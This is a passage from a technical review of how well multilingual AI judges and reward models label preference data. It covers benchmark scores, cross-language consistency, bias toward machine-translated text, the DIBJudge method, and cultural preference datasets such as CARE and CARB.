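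GPT-4o appears twice, with scores almost five points apart. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the higher score is an average of three runs that differed by less than a point. The two teams ran GPT-4o separately. Gureja and colleagues scored each category of pairs and then averaged the category scores, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues averaged over all the pairs in a language. Maths and code make up only one of the four categories but half the pairs, so a judge that gets 95% of those pairs right and 75% of the others scores 80% by the first method and 85% by the second. The prompts may also have differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

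Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge. *CROCO* compares its own 90.8% for Qwen3.6 with an 81.1% for GPT-4o that it takes from Gureja and colleagues, a lead of almost ten points. The lead would be five points against the newer GPT-4o figure. Separate measurements sometimes match, though. *mR3* reports 86.6% for Qwen3-8B, within half a point of the figure in the table.

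### A test designed for several languages

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, objected to translating whole preference datasets, partly because an English test contains none of the problems that arise only in other languages. Their benchmark has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, in five parts:

| Part | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | Model's solution with the correct answer | Model's solution with a wrong answer |
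| Language mixing | 1,203 | GPT-4o's answer, edited by native speakers | The same answer with foreign words inserted |
| Safety | 914 | GPT-4o-mini's refusal | Unsafe English answer, machine-translated |
| Linguistics | 450 | Correct answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | Incorrect answer |
| Chat | 444 | Answer that OpenAssistant volunteers ranked higher | Answer that they ranked lower |

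The chat and linguistics pairs in MM-Eval come mainly from people, but they make up less than a fifth of the total, and models wrote most of the other responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues are therefore only partly right to treat MM-Eval, unlike M-RewardBench, as native-speaker data. MM-Eval's main advantage is that it doesn't carry labels over from English. In most parts, the chosen response is verifiably correct, or people preferred it in the original language.

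The twelve labelling models that Son and colleagues tested averaged below 70% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 69.9%, and the best, an earlier Skywork reward model, scored 76.2%. Newer models do better here too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 82.2% for Qwen3-8B and 87.5% for DIBJudge, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o. On M-RewardBench, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o were less than half a point apart, so the gap between them depends heavily on the benchmark.

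On the safety pairs, GPT-4o preferred the refusal only 37.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 7.8%, both well below chance. This is surprising because Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent than the translated unsafe answers. Perhaps the judges favored any answer that appeared helpful. A developer who used GPT-4o this way to label safety data would mostly train the policy to comply with dangerous requests.

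Son and colleagues also tested whether a labelling model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its usefulness. They had each model pick the best of several sampled responses and compared the quality of the picks. The models' ranking on MM-Eval correlated significantly with their ranking by pick quality, but their rankings on English and machine-translated benchmarks did not.

A separate part of MM-Eval measures consistency, using reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated into 122 languages. The chosen response is the original exercise, and the rejected one combines a passage, question and answers from different exercises. For each language $i$, the researchers calculate the gap $\Delta S_i$ between the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The consistency index is the average gap divided by the largest:

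$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

If the gaps are 4 points in English, 3 in Thai and 2 in Zulu, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.75. A judge with equal gaps in every language would score 1. Son and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, models gave lower scores to good responses and higher scores to bad ones, which narrowed the gap.

### Does the verdict change with the language?

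*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) studied consistency across 25 languages and five tasks: question answering, maths, translation, dialogue and summarisation. Five judge models received the same reference answers in each language and had to either say whether each answer was correct or grade it from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

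Their measure is Fleiss' kappa, which statisticians normally use for agreement among several human raters. Here each language counts as a rater. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $\bar P$ is how often two languages receive the same verdict, averaged over all pairs of languages and all answers. $P_e$ is how often they would match by chance, given how common each verdict is. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

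For example, a judge might mark the same four answers in English, German and Swahili. It calls the first two correct in all three languages, the third correct in English and German, and the fourth correct only in English. The verdicts match for every pair of languages on the first two answers, but for only one pair in three on each of the others, so the average agreement is $\bar P$ = (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/4 ≈ 0.667. Nine of the twelve verdicts are "correct", so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e$ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Kappa is then (0.667 − 0.625)/0.375 ≈ 0.11, which means the verdicts match only slightly more often than they would by chance.

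Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results they list for each judge and task average somewhat lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent judge. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and Aya Expanse, which Cohere trained specifically for multilingual use, had no clear advantage. Agreement with English was especially poor in low-resource languages. For maths in Telugu, it fell to 0.002 for one judge, which is no better than chance.

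The judges were better than these low values suggest. Every answer in the study was a reference answer, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, and kappa is low when one verdict is that common and the few exceptions don't coincide across languages. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in the question-answering task and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Its kappa was low because its few errors fell on different answers in different languages. GPT-4o had its highest kappa, 0.54, on summaries, but it accepted only 65.6% of them, and its verdicts in any two languages matched about 79% of the time.

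The study also didn't test preference pairs. Judges scored one answer at a time, and never had to recognise a bad one.

As a remedy, Fu and Liu took a majority vote among the three open-weight judges. They compared the result with the least consistent of the three, which a developer might choose by accident. The table also includes the most consistent judge, for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Task | Least consistent judge | Majority vote | Most consistent judge |
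|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Summarisation | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Voting protects against choosing a poor judge, except in translation. It beat the best of the three judges in only two tasks, so a developer who already knows which judge is best for a task gains little from adding the others. Asking for a short explanation with each grade was cheaper than voting and raised GPT-4o's kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32. Detailed grading rules didn't reliably help.

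### Prompts that help one judge and hurt another

Much of the advice about prompting judges comes from tests in English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) tested nine prompting strategies on four open-weight judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The tests produced 1.07 million scores in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages.

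The choice of judge accounted for an estimated 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the combination of the two. A strategy raised scores with one judge and lowered them with another, so a general ranking of prompts is of little use.

In the clearest example, translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32, for the same texts. The largest drop in any one language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. People had written most of the texts as reference answers, so higher scores were generally more accurate. However, Gemma's gain partly made up for low initial scores. With plain English instructions, it gave correct answers to questions an average score of only 2.29, far below the other judges.

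The judges also disagreed about which strategies produced the highest scores, especially in low-resource languages. For translations, the average rank correlation between two judges' orderings of the strategies was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. *mR3*'s finding that English instructions worked best for its own models may therefore not apply to other judges.

Mehrabi and colleagues, like Fu and Liu, scored single texts, so a change in scores doesn't necessarily change preference labels. If a prompt adds 0.83 points to both responses in a pair, the same response still scores higher.

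### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on the policy. Suppose a developer has 1,000 German preference pairs and a judge that labels 80% of them correctly.

If the errors are random, 800 of the 1,000 pairs push the policy in the right direction and 200 push it the other way, so the net push at the start of DPO training is 600 instead of 1,000. The policy still learns the right preference, but from a weaker signal, and more pairs can make up for that.

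Now suppose the judge makes mistakes only when the better response is the more formal one. It labels 800 pairs correctly, but in the other 200 it prefers "Hi Mark" to *Herr Vogt*. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the policy learns to address landlords by their first names. Training on more pairs labeled this way reinforces the habit.

Majority voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three judges each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, the majority vote mislabels 10.4%. If all three learned the same English conventions and mislabel the same pairs, the majority vote still mislabels 20%.

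The smaller score gaps that Son and colleagues found in low-resource languages would mostly add random error to the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the better response has an 88% chance of being labeled as preferred when it leads by two points, and a 62% chance when it leads by half a point.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes a systematic error in which evaluators score the same content higher in lower-resource languages. The error cancels out when both responses in a pair are in the same language, but it can do harm when a developer compares responses across languages or keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold, since a weak Hebrew response might pass where an equally weak English one would fail. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the error seems to be small in widely spoken European languages. *CROCO* used it to score one model's responses to the same prompts in seven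 of these languages, and the average scores differed by at most 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of about 6 points within a language.

Consistency tests can miss systematic errors. A judge that applies American standards of politeness in every language will give the same verdict on an email in English, German and Japanese, so its kappa across languages will be perfect. Fu and Liu assume that a verdict should depend on content, not language, which is right for a maths problem but often wrong for a greeting.

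### Who checks the judges against native speakers?

Comparing a model with native speakers can reveal such an error, but few projects do this for every language they cover. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a July 2026 review, searched the main archive of language-technology papers up to November 2025. It found 650 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned language models as judges. Only 49 of those also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of the 49 used a model to evaluate text.

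More than half of the 33 papers in the review compared the judge with human or reference labels in some way. But the review counts a paper if it checked at least one language, even if it studied many. The review found that most studies relied on a single judge, and that researchers tended to trust judges too much outside English. It leaves out papers that use models to label training data, so it doesn't show how often developers check preference labels.

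Model judges can agree poorly with native speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared the two on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for how correct the text was as Bashkir, the last of which wasn't statistically significant. The judges' average scores also covered a much narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers. On correctness, the judges rated the very old GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers rated YandexGPT higher.

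Developers often check one model's labels against another's instead, as Dang and colleagues did with their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. If two models agree on 90% of pairs, their accuracies can't differ by more than ten points, but both could be 95% accurate or both could be 55% accurate. Models trained on similar English data are also likely to make the same mistakes.

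Disagreement between judges is just as hard to interpret without a native speaker. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained a 3-billion-parameter Aya model on preference pairs labelled by Skywork-Reward-V2, then had two judges compare its answers with those of the original model. In Danish, Qwen3.6 gave the trained model a length-corrected win rate of 61.0%, and Magistral gave it 49.3%. No Danish speaker compared the answers. The researchers doubt that Magistral can judge several of the languages well, because it scored lower on M-RewardBench. They may be right, but M-RewardBench contains no Danish. Qwen3.6 also comes from the same family as the model underneath Skywork-Reward-V2, so it may share the preferences that the Aya model learned in training.

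## Do automatic judges favour translated text over text written by people?

A bias towards translated text over text written by people would be especially harmful in synthetic preference data, because every round of labelling would reward the translationese that developers want to remove. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported such a bias in March 2026, strongest in low-resource languages. The figures they list support a weaker conclusion, that judges in these languages often miss what is wrong with a machine-made response.

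### The back-translation test

The team took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension exercises. Ten of the languages have plenty of digital text and data (e.g. Japanese and Turkish), ten have a moderate amount (e.g. Greek and Thai) and ten have little (e.g. Khmer and Zulu). For each item, the team paired two responses, the human version and the same text back-translated by the translation model NLLB. The two had to be within 5% of each other in length, so that a judge couldn't simply pick the longer one.

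The judge saw each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the same response both times. Bias severity is the share of these consistent verdicts that favour the machine version:

$$S = \frac{M}{M + H}$$

Here $M$ is the number of items on which the judge picks the machine version in both orders, and $H$ is the number on which it picks the human version in both. If a judge is consistent on 150 of 200 items and picks the machine version in 60 of those 150, the severity is 60/150 = 0.40.

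In the test's "parallel" form, both responses are correct and differ only in wording. In its "perturbed" form, the machine version also contains a small error, such as the wrong option marked as the answer, so a perfect judge would have a severity of 0.

GPT-4o's severity was minimal in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. The paper plots these results without listing the values, but it does list values for a Qwen3 judge on perturbed pairs from Belebele, Aya (answers to open-ended questions) and XL-Sum (news summaries).

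| Dataset | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |

The lowest value for any language is 0.045, for English in Aya, and the highest is 0.472, for Yoruba in Aya.

### Preference or guesswork?

A judge that favours machine text should have a severity above 0.5, and none of the values listed for the Qwen3 judge is that high. Even in Yoruba, it chose the human version in 53% of its consistent verdicts. That is a poor result because the machine version contained an error, but a judge can make many such mistakes without preferring translated text.

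Random guessing alone can raise the severity. Suppose a judge can identify the better response in 100 of 200 pairs and guesses at random each time it sees one of the others. Its guesses will agree across both orders for about 50 of those 100 pairs, and about 25 of those 50 verdicts will favour the machine version. The severity is then 25/150, or about 0.17, close to the low-resource average on XL-Sum.

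Judges probably guess a lot in these languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B scored close to chance.

Parallel pairs test preference better because they contain no added errors, but a severity of 0 may not be the right target for them. If native readers preferred the human wording in 80 of 100 pairs, a judge that agreed with them every time would have a severity of 0.2, and a judge with a severity of 0 would judge translated text too harshly. Zhang and colleagues treated the human version as the right answer in every pair.

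Their published examples also make it doubtful that the pairs isolate translationese. In a parallel Chinese pair from Aya, the machine version uses 乃 for "is" and 然 for "but", literary words that one wouldn't expect in a translation from English. In the perturbed examples from Aya and XL-Sum, the "machine" response is the human text with a few words changed, not a back-translation. For example, the human answer about cooking oil in Aya advises moderation "to avoid too much fat", and the machine version differs only in saying "to promote fat intake".

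A judge that picks this answer has missed an error, and translationese can't be the reason. Of the three perturbed examples, only the one from Belebele has both an error and different wording. If the other pairs resemble these examples, the Aya and XL-Sum results measure how well the judge spots errors.

### Who wrote the human versions?

Most of the human text in Belebele is translated. Annotators wrote 900 multiple-choice questions in English about 488 English passages from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *The Belebele Benchmark*). Native speakers had already translated the passages for an earlier dataset. People fluent in English and the target language then translated the questions and answers without machine translation, and another person proofread them. The translators had to keep their wording in line with the translated passages so that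 the questions would be equally hard in every language. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase translationese.

The Belebele test compares a human translation with a machine translation. For a Kyrgyz exercise, for example, a person translated the English original into Kyrgyz, and NLLB then translated the Kyrgyz into another language (presumably English) and back. Both versions can contain translationese. A judge that picks the second may prefer NLLB's translation to the person's, which is weak evidence of how it would treat text that a Kyrgyz speaker wrote in Kyrgyz.

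Only the English exercises are originals rather than translations. The Qwen3 judge's severity for English was 0.072, within the range for the other high-resource languages (0.065 to 0.100).

Aya and XL-Sum come closer to a test of native text. Volunteers wrote many of the Aya answers in their own languages, and the XL-Sum summaries come from BBC news sites. But some Aya answers are edited versions of existing text, and the BBC probably adapts some stories from English. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the references as "human-authored or high-quality translated" and don't separate the two kinds.

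Three low-resource languages appear in all three datasets, which allows a rough comparison of the Qwen3 judge's severity.

| Language | Belebele | XL-Sum | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.122 | 0.303 | 0.376 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.111 | 0.160 | 0.174 |
| Pashto | 0.168 | 0.176 | 0.244 |

Severity is lowest on Belebele, where the human text is certainly a translation. This is what one would expect if judges undervalue native text in particular. However, the difference between Belebele and XL-Sum in Pashto is well within the margin of error, and a wrong claim in a summary may be harder to spot than a wrong option marked as the answer.

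### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes for the bias. One is that a model trained mostly on English may represent all text in relation to English, so a judge may favour text whose internal representation is closer to English. To measure this closeness, they took the cosine similarity between a text's representation and the average representation of English text at each layer of the model, then averaged over the layers. They subtracted the machine version's score from the human version's, so a negative result means the machine version is closer to English.

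The other proposed cause is predictability. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens whose English translation is $e$, the average surprisal is

$$s(x) = -\frac{\log P(x \mid e)}{T}$$

where $P(x \mid e)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text after reading the English version.

The researchers divided the machine version's surprisal by the human version's. A ratio below 1, such as 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, means the machine version is easier to predict from the English.

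The machine version won more often when it was closer to English, and its wins clustered at low surprisal ratios. But the appendix reports the opposite sign for the first relationship, and describes the measure as the structural divergence between a translation and its source. The two accounts conflict unless they concern different measures.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that judges rely on either property, because differences in quality could explain both the property and the judge's preference. Suppose the person who translated a Zulu exercise made a mistake that NLLB's version doesn't contain. The machine version would then be more predictable and also better, and a judge that chose it for being better would produce the same correlation. A stronger test would change a text's predictability while keeping its quality fixed, for example by using rarer synonyms that native readers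 like just as much.

The surprisal measure is also biased towards translated text, because it scores each version by how likely it is as a translation from English. In Kunz and colleagues' Swedish test, Gemma 3 favoured the human wording less often when it was also given the English sentence. Without the English, translated text can be harder to predict. When Mora and colleagues measured perplexity on the prompts alone, translated prompts scored 15.34 and the versions rewritten to sound natural scored 14.06, though Gemma was used in both the rewriting and the measuring, which probably lowered the score of the rewritten prompts. A judge comparing two Kyrgyz responses isn't given an English version of either, so it isn't obvious why predictability from English should affect its verdict.

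Zhou and colleagues tested whether predictability explains a related bias. When only one of two answers was in English, most judges tended to choose it, although they were told to ignore the language. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answer's language to the analysis explained more, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. Predictability may therefore be a weak explanation in the languages where Zhang and colleagues found the highest severity. But all the non-English answers were human translations, so this experiment didn't compare native with translated text either.

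### DIBJudge

Zhang and colleagues built DIBJudge to reduce this bias. It puts a small encoder in front of a Qwen3 judge, and the encoder turns the input into two sets of features. The judge bases its verdict on the first set and its instructions. The second set is used only during training, to capture traces of translation. The training loss is a weighted sum of four parts.

The task loss is lower when the judge reaches the right verdict from the first set of features. The compression loss limits how much the first set can retain about the text, so it tends to drop details that don't help the verdict. The bias loss trains the second set on two side tasks, one that uses back-translated text to capture closeness to English and one that sorts texts into bins by how probable they are. The last part adds up the squared covariances between the two sets. If a feature in the first set tends to rise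 whenever one in the second set signals a translation, this penalty grows, and training pushes that information out of the first set.

Training has two stages. The first trains a new layer to pass the encoder's features to the judge, while the judge's own weights stay frozen. The second trains that layer together with a small set of weights added to the judge.

The table compares the severity of DIBJudge on perturbed pairs with that of an ordinarily fine-tuned judge.

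| Dataset | High: ordinary | High: DIBJudge | Middle: ordinary | Middle: DIBJudge | Low: ordinary | Low: DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.074 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| XL-Sum | 0.086 | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.012 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Aya | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.138 | 0.055 | 0.266 | 0.164 |

DIBJudge did better everywhere. The paper says the improvement is strongest in low-resource languages, but the percentage drop in these figures is smallest there. On Belebele, severity fell by about 84% in high-resource languages and by 17% in low-resource ones.

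DIBJudge also improved accuracy. The fairest comparison is with *mR3*'s judge, which has the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base and the same training data. DIBJudge scored 2.8 points higher on M-RewardBench and 2.2 points higher on MM-Eval, so the method itself seems to improve accuracy. In another test, the correlation between a response's length and its rating was 0.31 for DIBJudge, compared with 0.55 for ordinary fine-tuning, although training had not targeted length.

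To check that DIBJudge's two sets of features were separate, the team trained a simple classifier to tell human text from machine-translated text. It was right 82.4% of the time with an ordinary judge's features, 96.1% with DIBJudge's second set, and 50.3%, about chance, with the first set, which determines the verdict.

This is a success for the method, but it changes what the low severities mean. If the features behind the verdict don't reveal which response is machine-translated, the judge has no basis for preferring the human version as such. On pairs that differ only in wording, its severity should be near 0.5. A severity of 0.012 must come mostly from something else, and the obvious candidate is the errors in the machine versions. DIBJudge then looks like a judge that is better at catching errors, and how it treats translationese is still unclear. (A simple classifier can miss subtler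 traces of translation, so the argument isn't airtight.)

The figures also may not apply to the final version of the method. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues for the ICML 2026 conference describes a different compression step, vector quantization, which replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. In the March paper's comparison, vector quantization lowered severity slightly, from 0.091 to 0.082, but cut accuracy on M-RewardBench from 89.3% to 84.9%.

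### Why did translated answers lose 91% of the time?

Dang and colleagues' reward model rejected the translated answer in 91% of pairs, but this doesn't necessarily contradict a bias towards translated text. The two answers in each pair came from models of different strength, so they differed in content and quality as well as wording. In the back-translation test, both versions have the same content apart from any errors added by translation.

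A single labeller could produce both results. Suppose it adds 0.5 points to any translated text, and the direct answers are 2.8 points better on average than the translated ones. The direct answer then leads by 2.3 points and wins 91% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the same labeller compares two versions of one text, and the human wording is 0.2 points better, the bonus puts the machine-translated version 0.3 points ahead, so that version wins 57% of the time.

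However, the listed figures can be explained without such a bonus. On Belebele in high-resource languages, the Qwen3 judge chose the human version in 92% of its consistent verdicts, almost the same rate at which Dang and colleagues' reward model chose the direct answer. Dang and colleagues' dataset also contains no languages from the low-resource group, where Zhang and colleagues found the problem serious.

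A judge's preference for translated text can change the label only when a pair mixes translated and human-written text, such as a machine translation and a human reference. In widely spoken languages, the evidence suggests that judges usually choose the better response in such pairs. In low-resource languages their labels are much less useful, whether because of bias or guesswork. If a developer used the Qwen3 judge to label Yoruba pairs like those from Aya and kept 100 with consistent verdicts, about 53 would train the policy towards the correct response and 47 towards the one with an error, leaving a net benefit of only 6 pairs.

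## Do synthetic preferences carry one culture's knowledge and values into other languages?

Preference data can bring one culture's assumptions into another language even when every response is fluent. The evidence is strongest for cultural knowledge, since training on pairs about a culture usually improves a model's answers about it more than training on general pairs does. Judges and reward models also tend to prefer secular and Western answers, but it is much less clear how strongly the policy picks up this bias in training.

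### How a culture gets into a preference pair

Suppose someone in Osaka asks, in Japanese, what to bring to a neighbour's funeral. Guests there usually bring money in a special envelope. A set of translated English prompts probably doesn't contain this question. If a developer adds it, an English-centred generator may suggest flowers in both responses, and the policy can't learn about the envelope whichever response is labelled as better. If one response does mention the envelope, a judge model that has learned only English customs may rate cash as tactless and choose the flowers.

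This example involves knowledge (that the custom exists) and a social norm (that a guest should follow it). Values are harder to label because people in the same society disagree about them. If a user asks whether to move a widowed father into a care home, the generator might stress independence in both responses, or the judge might rank a response that stresses independence above one that stresses family duty.

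Ideas of harm also vary between cultures. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. To see what is wrong with it, a labeller has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

Aakanksha and colleagues also point out that translated English prompts often have a Western focus. This is probably true of the ShareGPT prompts in Dang and colleagues' dataset, which all began as English conversations. ShareGPT also contains other languages, and Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, traced about 142,000 non-English examples in one popular training mixture to it. But the most common languages in that mixture after English were Spanish and French, and the mixture had only 71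 examples in Bengali.

Prompts that native speakers write aren't necessarily about their culture either. Guo and colleagues removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, from the volunteer-written Aya dataset. They kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic.

### CARE's questions and ratings

Those examples became part of *CARE* (April 2025), which has 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. The questions cover cultural entities, opinions about them, social norms, everyday commonsense, and literacy, including proverbs and slang. Existing datasets had very little on norms and commonsense, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock and wrote 646 more questions. One is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is the start of the film or of the trailers.

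Nine models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, answered each question. Their answers alone would total about 31,400, so people wrote very few of the candidate responses. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters scored the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the culture. For training, the highest-rated response to each question became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.

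The team trained four models with DPO on CARE and, separately, on three general-purpose sets: translated versions of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and the human-labelled HelpSteer3-Preference. GPT-4 ranked the responses in UltraFeedback, while the labels in OpenOrca are based on the assumption that GPT-4's response is better than Llama's. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to 150 held-out questions per language against a human-written answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native annotators.

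| Model | Chinese: before DPO | UltraFeedback | OpenOrca | HelpSteer3 | CARE | Arabic: before DPO | UltraFeedback | OpenOrca | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 4.89 | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.46 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.26 | 6.13 | 6.90 | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.56 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.43 | 7.00 | 7.61 | 4.62 | 4.85 | 4.88 | 5.06 |
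| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

Human rating alone did not help. HelpSteer3 lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models, and with Llama-3.1 it did no better than OpenOrca, whose labels involve no judgment of quality. CARE gave three of the four models their best Chinese score. The paper says that CARE did better with 3 to 17 times fewer pairs, which is true when it is compared with the translated sets in Arabic and Japanese. In Chinese, all four sets had between 1,100 and 2,000 pairs, so size can't explain much of the result there.

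In Arabic, Llama-3.1 did as well when trained on translated UltraFeedback as on CARE, and CARE led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points with the other models. CARE's advantage may have been smaller because it has 644 Arabic training questions, about a third of the number of pairs in the translated set.

The test favours CARE in one respect, because its questions come from the same pool as CARE's training questions. CARE training also helped most of the models on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, though not on the Arabic part of one test. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) later found uneven benefits using their own multiple-choice questions about behaviour in Arab countries. After DPO on CARE's Arabic pairs, the Arabic-centred model Jais rose from 39.4% to 45.6% on the Arabic questions, while Qwen2.5 stayed at 57.6%. On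 the English versions, Jais gained 1.4 points and Qwen2.5 gained 4.2.

### Do the questions matter more than the ratings?

The CARE team's MAPO baseline, run on CARE's questions without ratings from native speakers, gives a hint. MAPO labels a model's answers by how well they match its English answer. With Llama-3.1, it achieved most of the gain from native ratings in Chinese (4.75 against 4.89) and scored higher than native ratings in Arabic (4.11 against 3.87) and Japanese (3.29 against 3.11).

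Native ratings did better in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language, so they add some value. MAPO may also have had an advantage because its answers came from the model being trained. Still, asking about the culture seems to produce much of the benefit, whoever labels the answers.

Good questions alone weren't enough, though. Ordinary fine-tuning on CARE's human-written answers left Llama-3.1's Chinese score almost unchanged at 3.81 and lowered Qwen2.5's from 7.29 to 5.40.

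Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. Mistral's results fit this account, since it gained less than 0.1 points in Chinese and its score on Chinese entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Llama-3.1's results don't fit as well, because it started only slightly higher than Mistral in Chinese and then gained more than any other model in all three languages. Perhaps it already had more cultural knowledge than its first answers showed, and DPO trained it to use that knowledge.

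A model has to get the facts it lacks from something other than preference pairs. Swallow, a version of Llama-3.1 trained further on Japanese text, scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, about three points above the original's 2.63. DPO on CARE then raised Swallow's score by about 0.3, to 6.01.

Norms are especially hard to learn from text. The Chinese annotators could answer 96% of the questions about norms without looking anything up, but only half of those about entities. The best page Google found, however, scored an average of 5.63 on entities and only 2.69 on norms. Native speakers rarely write down what everyone around them knows. For norms and commonsense, searching in English found better pages than searching in the native language. A model trained on web text may therefore be more accurate about a country's dynasties than about its table manners, and its information about those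 manners may come from foreigners' accounts.

### Can reward models recognise the right culture?

A developer who can't pay native raters will use a judge or reward model instead. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test for such models. It has 8,576 sets of four responses, covering ten cultures and four domains (commonsense knowledge, values, safety and language). The model must pick the one good response in each set, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

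The team produced the good response by giving a strong model correct reference material about the culture, and the other three by giving models material that didn't match the question. A wrong answer about a Japanese funeral might therefore be a sensible answer about a funeral somewhere else, so a labeller can't rely on poor writing alone to spot it.

Qwen3-235B did best on CARB, with an average of 76.5%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 75.9%. The best model trained specifically to output scores, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. Models scored highest on safety and lowest on values. English wasn't easier than other languages for most of the top models. Qwen3-235B scored 71.5% in English, 69.9% in Arabic and 83.4% in German, but the questions differ between languages, so these figures don't show that it understands German culture best. GPT-4o translated many of the questions from English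 sources before people corrected them, so CARB isn't a fully native test.

The team next tested what the scores depend on. They took 300 responses in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed each in four ways. For example, if a response said "In Japan, guests take off their shoes at the door", one change would have the guests keep their shoes on. The other three would delete "In Japan", rephrase the sentence, and translate it into another language. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first change and little after the other three.

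Only three of the ten models behaved this way, and they were among the best on CARB. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes. The test counts a change of language as superficial, which is a little unfair because someone who asks in Arabic normally wants an Arabic answer. But if a reward model's scores depend more on phrasing than on the custom itself, models trained on its labels will learn to prioritize phrasing too.

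CARB scores also predict how useful a reward model is for training. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one Llama-based model with 17 reward models, then tested the copies on cultural questions. A straight-line relationship with the CARB score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results (r² above 0.6), compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench. The weak relationship for M-RewardBench is to be expected, because half of that benchmark is maths and code. Developers choosing a reward model therefore can't judge its cultural competence from a high score on translated general-purpose pairs.

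### Think-as-Locals

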